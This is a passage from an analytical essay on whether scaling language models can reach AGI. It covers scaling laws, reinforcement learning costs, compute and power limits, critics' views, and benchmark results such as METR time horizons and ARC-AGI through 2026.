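Many of these results could come from one person with consistent beliefs. The earlier invented forecaster gave the five degrees of novelty 10%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 15% as the step that AGI will turn out to need. Suppose that every degree 4 method is a neural network, and that two-thirds of the methods nobody has formulated would be neural networks too. She could then answer as follows:

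| Question | Degrees that count as "yes" | Her probability | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | 1 and 2 | 35% | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely (AAAI) |
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | 1 to 3 | 65% | 44% (Manifold) |
| Will it use deep learning? | 1 to 4, and two-thirds of 5 | 95% | Median 95% (Metaculus) |
| Will it need a method nobody has formulated? | 5 | 15% | No figure |

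The same forecaster could side with the AAAI majority, bet on a transformer at Manifold's price and agree with the median on deep learning. If she gave an unknown method a 15% chance, she could also have chosen "currently completely unknown" in the 2012 poll, which asked only what "might" contribute. A newspaper could accurately describe her as a sceptic about current AI or as a believer in neural networks.

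Some disagreements remain after this exercise. A supporter of scaling who gives degrees 1 and 2 an 80% chance contradicts the AAAI majority, provided both mean the same thing by "current approaches". Hassabis disagrees with anyone who expects AGI to discard large foundation models, as LeCun does when he says a completely different approach is needed. That disagreement is about whether to build on the transformer or replace it, which is roughly the difference between the 50% and 38% answers in the four-answer market.

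None of these sources gives a usable probability for degree 5. The 2012 poll had an option for it, but respondents could also choose other approaches. The AAAI item did not cover what would succeed if scaling failed, and the Manifold answer combines unknown methods with JEPA. A survey could measure belief in an undiscovered method only by listing the methods already proposed and having respondents divide 100% between the five degrees.

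## How far can scaling language models go?

Most of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. The argument they were rejecting has four steps:

1. A language model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount as developers give it more parameters, data and computing power.
2. Lower error has so far brought broader ability.
3. Developers can still increase all three inputs.
4. They may therefore reach AGI without a new method.

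Good evidence supports the first step, although researchers have had to correct the formulas. The second holds for general ability but not for any particular ability. The third is true for now, but costs can't keep rising at their present rate for long.

### Error falls predictably

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Then they fitted one equation to the results:

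L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average over all tokens of the error −ln p.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", nobody can be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
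- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. B and β do the same two jobs for D.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. DeepMind's test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and the formula shows what ten times as much of both would achieve:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
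|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Operations, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.12. The typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. But the increase halves the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above E, and another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again.

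In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. According to this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so many of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were too big for their training data. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher.

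The Chinchilla constants were wrong too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the equation, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13%. With the new constants, unrounded, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, a gain of 0.09 instead of 0.12. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the old constants in its account of the law.

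The equation still held after the correction, and it has held far outside the range of models used to fit it. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) quotes OpenAI as reporting that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. No known theory guarantees that the curve will continue. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, which suggests that projections from small models can mislead.

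### Why the loss does not tell us which abilities appear

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't test anything difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a thousand is the answer to a problem that takes several steps of reasoning. If a model raises the probability it gives those answers from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. The hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by more than fifty times that amount. A model could therefore gain or fail to gain an important ability with hardly any visible effect on the loss curve.

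Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 collections they tested, but did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of that may be chance, since both models scored below 45% on all four and guessing gives 25%.

Larger comparisons found the same problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed the loss predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, models got worse with scale, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, or showed no clear trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a way to forecast the sudden jumps by giving smaller models extra training on the task. The method works only up to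 about four times the scale of the models tested, while each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) quotes the 39% figure but also reports a result more favorable to scaling. It found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found models with equal loss but different abilities, which may not conflict with this result if their training data differed. If the fixed-data result holds for the largest models, replacing the transformer with another text predictor would reduce the compute needed for the same abilities but wouldn't add new ones at a given loss. The result doesn't apply to designs like JEPA, which don't predict tokens.

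So supporters of scaling can expect a larger model to be better at many things, but they can't use the loss curve to show that it will gain a particular ability that smaller models lack.

### Progress up to autumn 2026

Measured ability has been rising quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

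| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR changed its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, though for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

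METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The method needs many tasks that the model fails, and METR doesn't have enough very long ones. If the estimates levelled off at 16 hours, the trend alone wouldn't show whether progress had stopped or METR had run out of long enough tasks.

Epoch's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. The best score rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 142 with o1 in December 2024 and 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The rate between GPT-5 and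 GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, so the index shows no slowdown yet.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch cut the set from 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But that correction cannot plausibly account for such a large rise.

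This was fast even for AI benchmarks, which often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. But METR's tasks and FrontierMath both come from fields where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best in those fields, so the two benchmarks probably overstate progress elsewhere.

### How much of the gain came from scale?

In Patel's 2023 essay, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic objected that nobody had used reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model nine months later, and developers have since greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the compute used for it grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's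 Grok-3 and Grok-4.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, separates two effects of this training. The model reasons better within a given number of tokens, and it learns to make good use of far more. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.7, which was probably built from it. The first effect gave a noticeable improvement, but most of the gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

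Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning, including many of METR's. Long tasks take many steps, so some of the extra tokens are used to carry out those steps.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much of the gains since 2024 came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or the harness, and these depend on one another. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning, although the advantage levels off beyond 32 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models also reach a higher final score. Reinforcement learning has therefore made large pretrained models more valuable, and pretraining accounts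 for part of what the reasoning models can do. The harness also affects results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026).

Everything in this account is degree 1 or 2 on the five-step novelty scale. The record since 2024 is good evidence for the current approach as people define it in 2026, but much weaker evidence for the older idea that bigger pretraining runs alone would be enough.

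### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord's main claim in his November 2025 essay is that scaling reinforcement learning is so inefficient that it will soon become unaffordable. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing the model's score on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. When OpenAI let the model use 100 times as much compute to answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half as large, Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

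He rounded generously, since a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies that a 60-point gain would take an increase of about 4,300 times. But a later chart for o1 and o3 fits his figure better, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

The next step is to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute brings about the same gain as 1,000 times more compute at the time of use. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so he doubles three to six:

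| To match this increase | Reinforcement learning must grow by |
|---|---|
| 3 times the compute for answering | 10 times |
| 100 times the compute for answering | 10,000 times |
| 100 times the pretraining compute, or one GPT generation | 1,000,000 times |

Ord attributes the inefficiency of reinforcement learning to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

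This hardly mattered at first because developers used so little compute for reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. By July 2025, Grok 4 appeared to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, judging by a chart from xAI. At that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5, and each later tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord calculates that getting one GPT generation's improvement this way would require xAI to replace each of Grok 4's 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that held them all, and would use five years of the world's electricity.

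Ord thought that developers could scale up tenfold once or twice more. After that, they would depend on longer reasoning, which they have to pay for every time someone uses the model. In another essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the rising time horizons that METR reports for AI agents mask rising costs.

#### The replies

Epoch AI replied that Ord was basing a lot on limited data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original charts, there were few data points, and outsiders can't see the details that affect such slopes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' training recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as much as a common older method with each tenfold increase in compute, although they tested it with much less compute than o1 or o3 used.

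If companies did double the slope, reinforcement learning would be as efficient as longer reasoning, and the millionfold increase in Ord's table would become a thousandfold increase. For a company that already spends equally on both kinds of training, that would multiply the total cost by about 500, while getting the same improvement from pretraining would multiply it by about 50. Ord's numbers would be far too pessimistic, but reinforcement learning alone would still be an expensive way to get the next generation.

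Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, support both sides. They found that reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here C is the compute used, M is the compute that brings half the gain, and s sets the steepness. If s is 1, a developer who uses M gets 50% of the possible gain, ten times M brings 91%, and a hundred times M brings 99%. They could fit the curve to the first half of a run and predict the rest accurately, which the scaling route requires. But the curve has a ceiling for any given model and training data, so after some point more compute adds almost nothing.

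The ceiling also depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of the test problems. Small changes like this are ordinary engineering, and they can matter more than another tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI also replies that the cost of any fixed ability falls fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total was about three times cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. This decline makes an ability affordable after a model first reaches it, but doesn't cover the cost of reaching the next one. Epoch AI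 also warns that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would make the trend look faster than it is.

In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord forecast only a bit of slowdown for 2026. He thought perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were possible, and that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on each task. The steady rise of Epoch's index through September 2026 therefore doesn't refute his argument. Progress after those two increases are used up will be a better test of it.

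### Data, money, chips and power

Pretraining has a different limit, the supply of fresh text. By the more conservative of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with ten trillion parameters should train on about 292 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as Chinchilla. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The formula assumes mostly fresh text, so when developers have to repeat text, loss may fall more slowly than the data term predicts.

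In 2023, Patel's sceptic thought that high-quality text would run out within a year and that AGI might need 100,000 times more data than existed. The believer expected models to generate their own data. This has partly happened, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own successful attempts. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that data from simulations and real-world interaction may solve the shortage relatively smoothly. But if Ord is right, such data carries very little information for the compute it takes, so companies would run short of compute instead of text.

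Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of compute into three parts. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation every year, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times. Better algorithms mean that a given result needs about a third as much compute as a year earlier. They multiply the three to get the growth of "effective compute", about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. The time it takes to get a hundredfold increase depends heavily on which of the three continue:

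| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 1.9 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 3.1 |
| Chips and spending | 3.75 times | 3.5 |
| Chips only | 1.5 times | 11.4 |

Spending will probably slow first. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI share serves customers. If the total grew by 77% every year, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than Germany's economy now produces in a year. The companies could justify spending that much only if AI were already earning enormous amounts.

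Electricity is a similar problem. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. A hundred times as much compute on the same chips would need about 95 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips or a longer training run would reduce the power needed, and splitting the run across several sites would reduce the power needed at each one.

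The algorithms row matters most to the question of method. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small improvements rather than to breakthroughs like the transformer. These gains therefore belong to the current approach, although they come from research rather than larger budgets. They might also slow if researchers had less new compute for experiments. Genewein and colleagues think a thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of the decade is plausible, but they find it equally plausible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

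In 2023, Patel estimated a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the sceptic's view that nothing even roughly like an LLM would get there. His 70% covers all four rows of the table, so someone who expected only bigger models with the same algorithms should have given a lower figure.

### What would a real plateau look like?

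People have claimed before that language models had reached a plateau. Patel's sceptic pointed to Google's Gemini Ultra, which was trained with an estimated five times GPT-4's compute but scored almost the same. The believer answered that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's methods. Models have improved a great deal since then, so whatever limited Gemini Ultra did not limit language models in general.

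A flat line can have several causes, and only some of them are evidence that AGI needs a new approach:

| What observers would see | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores stop near 100% on old tests, but keep rising on new and harder ones | The tests have run out |
| One company stalls while its rivals improve | A mistake at that company |
| Each tenfold increase in compute helps as much as before, but takes longer to arrive | Limits on money, chips or power |
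| The loss stops falling as the formula predicts | A shortage of good data, or a formula that fails at large scale |
| The loss falls on schedule, but several companies make little progress on hard new tests | Lower loss no longer brings the abilities that matter |

The result in the last row would be the strongest evidence against the scaling route, especially if more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning didn't help either. Outsiders might struggle to recognise it, because companies rarely publish their models' losses or how much compute they used.

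Epoch's index offers a rough way to tell whether progress has slowed because scaling has reached a plateau or because budgets are smaller. The index has risen by about 15 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Suppose it rises by only 5 points in 2028. If effective compute grew 2.2-fold that year, the old relationship still holds, because 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grew tenfold again, the returns have fallen by two-thirds. Algorithmic progress, which counts towards effective compute, has to be measured in separate experiments, because an analyst who inferred it from the index would attribute any slowdown to slow growth in effective compute and would never find a plateau.

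An index like this can also keep rising while one necessary ability doesn't improve. For example, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 under the Hendrycks definition of AGI without gaining any long-term memory.

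## Why do critics think a needed method is still missing?

Critics of the current approach think that GPT-5's lack of long-term memory is one of several gaps that scaling won't close. Their argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as learning new skills permanently, learning from few examples, and coping with problems unlike any seen before.
2. The current approach lacks these abilities, and scaling will not supply them.
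3. Human brains have them, so some method of producing them exists.
4. No method that researchers have tried so far does the same.

The critics conclude that AGI needs a method nobody has found. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the whole argument and expects the missing method to be a learning algorithm like the brain's. LeCun, Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also think that scaling will fall short, but each believes he knows roughly where to look for the missing method.

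| Critic | What he thinks LLMs lack | Where he would look |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The ability to keep building new concepts on top of old ones | The brain's learning algorithm, which nobody understands |
| LeCun | A model of how the world works | Learned world models such as JEPA |
| Marcus | Reliable reasoning with explicit symbols | Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Search through possible programs, guided by neural networks |

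Critics hold these beliefs firmly. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and still calls LLMs a dead end. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needs symbols at 80%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had given 60% and 34%. If any use of symbols counts as a paradigm shift, Marcus left only 10% for a shift to something else, while Alexander left 26%. So although Marcus was more sceptical about LLMs, he was less open to an answer that nobody had thought of.

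Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Known methods might still work in a combination or at a scale nobody has tried. There may also be no single missing method. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 separate constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that no one advance in architecture could satisfy them all.

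### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) doesn't consider today's LLMs AGI because they can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. People can do this with nobody more intelligent directing them. He thinks LLMs will never manage it, whatever training or software developers add, because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view, developers are using huge amounts of computing power and engineering to work around that lack.

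Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and evolution on the savannah didn't select for skill at physics or programming, yet people with the same basic brain design have mastered both. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, and none of the dozens of theories has led to a simulation with practical use today.

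The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which hold about 775 megabytes at two bits each. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 180 times as much. DNA therefore can't contain an adult's knowledge the way trained weights contain a model's. Evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning, along with instincts and some initial wiring.

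This is good evidence that a compact method exists, but it doesn't show that AGI needs that method or that the method is easy to find. Birds showed that flight was possible, and engineers achieved it without flapping wings. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's method. Researchers dispute how uniform the cortex is, too. If intelligence depends heavily on specialised structures elsewhere in the brain, the core may be less simple than Byrnes thinks. He anticipates this objection and replies that the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the genome.

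Another objection is that human intelligence depends on culture. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a society's "collective brain", which accumulates knowledge over generations, matters more than the individual mind. A person who grew up alone would invent very little. Byrnes can answer that human brains created culture without any outside teacher. But that took billions of people and thousands of years, so a machine with one brain's learning ability might still need to learn from many others.

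#### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes argues that a much better method could remain undiscovered despite how much money it would make. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that a proof could be hard to find and still be elegant.

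In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the problem in that example. If the proof is correct, it supports Byrnes's claim that an answer can exist for generations before anyone finds it. But it came partly from an LLM, the kind of system he expects to fall short. The proof doesn't look simple either. Its first version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic later cut to 76,000. Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, so their length may exaggerate how complicated the idea is.

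Byrnes's most extreme claim is his guess that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that companies used for LLMs in 2022. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²³ over 20 years. DeepMind used almost exactly that much compute to train Chinchilla in 2022. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if the brain does far less computation than this or a machine could skip most of it. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by several orders of magnitude, so he could be right, but the brain's existence is much weaker evidence that AGI needs so little compute than it is that AGI is possible.

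### Do errors compound?

LeCun has long argued that LLMs can't be reliable over long outputs because they write one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. If each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success over n steps is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would succeed 37% of the time over 100 steps and 0.004% of the time over 1,000. A 50% chance of success over 1,000 steps would require 99.93% accuracy per step.

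The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them. Suppose instead that a checker examines every step, never rejects a correct one, and makes the model redo any step in which it finds an error. The results depend heavily on how many errors the checker catches:

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
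| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The model is equally accurate at each attempt in every row. For example, if the model gets a step right on 99% of attempts and the checker catches 90% of errors, 0.1% of attempts end in an uncaught error and 0.9% lead to another try. The chance that the model eventually gets the step right is 0.99 ÷ 0.991, or about 99.9%.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few tasks. If a model always failed on one task in a hundred and never made a mistake on the others, it would still average 99% accuracy per step, but it would complete 99% of tasks of any length. But one mistake can also lead to others, because the model may treat it as true and build on it.

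A model doesn't have to be nearly perfect to write long proofs in Lean, because the program rejects invalid ones. A model that made independent errors and never corrected them would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines. METR's time horizons also suggest that models' error rates have fallen. The horizons rose at least 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, which couldn't have happened if errors had accumulated at a fixed rate.

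So LeCun's formula explains why LLMs need good feedback, but it doesn't show that they are limited to short tasks. Many jobs don't provide that feedback. A program can test code in seconds, while a company may need years to learn that its strategy was wrong. People also tend to make fewer mistakes as they practise a task. A checker can stop a model's mistake from doing damage, but a model that repeats the mistake on its fiftieth attempt hasn't learned from practice.

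### How much data does a child need?

Children learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. A typical child may hear around 100 million words by age 13. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is roughly 10,000 times as many.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see, touch and move things, and LLMs learn much more than a child does, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Some of the extra data is needed to cover those extra subjects. But a model trained on only 100 million words is much worse at language than a 13-year-old, so breadth can't explain the whole difference.

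A common reply is that evolution did the child's pretraining. Evolution can't have stored the missing text in DNA, because Chinchilla's training text would take up roughly 5.6 terabytes, about 7,000 times the capacity of the genome. It could have supplied a better learning rule or starting point, since a small amount of the right information can greatly reduce the data needed. That would explain how children learn from so much less, but it also supports the critics' claim that LLMs lack a better way of learning.

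A better answer from supporters of scaling is that pretraining on a large dataset happens only once and may give the model a good enough starting point to learn each new task quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives some evidence that a trained model can sometimes learn from less experience than a person. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

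Learning this way was still expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 running the model through its semi-private set of games, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Learning from few examples matters most for subjects on which nobody can collect a trillion words of text, such as a rare disease or the customs of a single company. The games show that a model can pick up rules quickly, but not how deep a body of knowledge it can acquire this way.

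### Unfamiliar problems and ARC-AGI

Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of skill are a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He made a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to measure how efficiently a solver learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by filling in enclosed shapes or moving objects until they touch. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

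ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the grid puzzles but made their rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions, so players must explore to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes.

| Version | Earlier score | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5%, according to OpenAI |
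| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0%, according to OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the provider's |

The figures for the first two versions in September 2026 come from a table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Company tables deserve some caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found that five figures had changed after publication. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself.

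Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came partly from better ways of using models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. The most important technique that year was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, tests it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. This error correction works because the example grids show whether a proposed rule is right.

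#### Why the harness made such a difference

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in how they handle memory. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to repeat earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it did, and at least 96.7% on the provider's harness at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

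These results suggest that remembering was a bigger obstacle than reasoning. Critics can say that the model needed outside help to remember what it had just learned, while supporters can say that ordinary software supplied that help without any new method. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the 99.9% figure because rival developers can't use the provider's harness. The figure is therefore a poor way to compare companies, but it is still informative about whether a new method is needed, because the features that ARC Prize describes are general-purpose and don't depend on knowing the rules of the games.

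#### Chollet's reading

Chollet said in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on "true generalization". When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He had written in February that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test, and that he expected models to master it in about a year. Models mastered it in about six months using the provider's harness, though outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI had prepared with similar games.

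His latest position is close to the one in ARC Prize's September post, which he reviewed before publication. The post calls GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, October 2026) repeats a much harsher remark by Chollet, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said this on a podcast in 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. The article adds that no LLM has come close to success on ARC-AGI, but that was no longer true when TechRadar published it.

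ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single test can cover every skill, so a high score shows only that models have closed one gap. ARC Prize has replaced its test each time models caught up, which can look like changing the standard but is consistent with this definition. AGI would have arrived when nobody could make a test that ordinary people found easy and machines found hard.

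### Marcus and symbolic world models

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games looked a lot like algebra, with a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules that governed them and its planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

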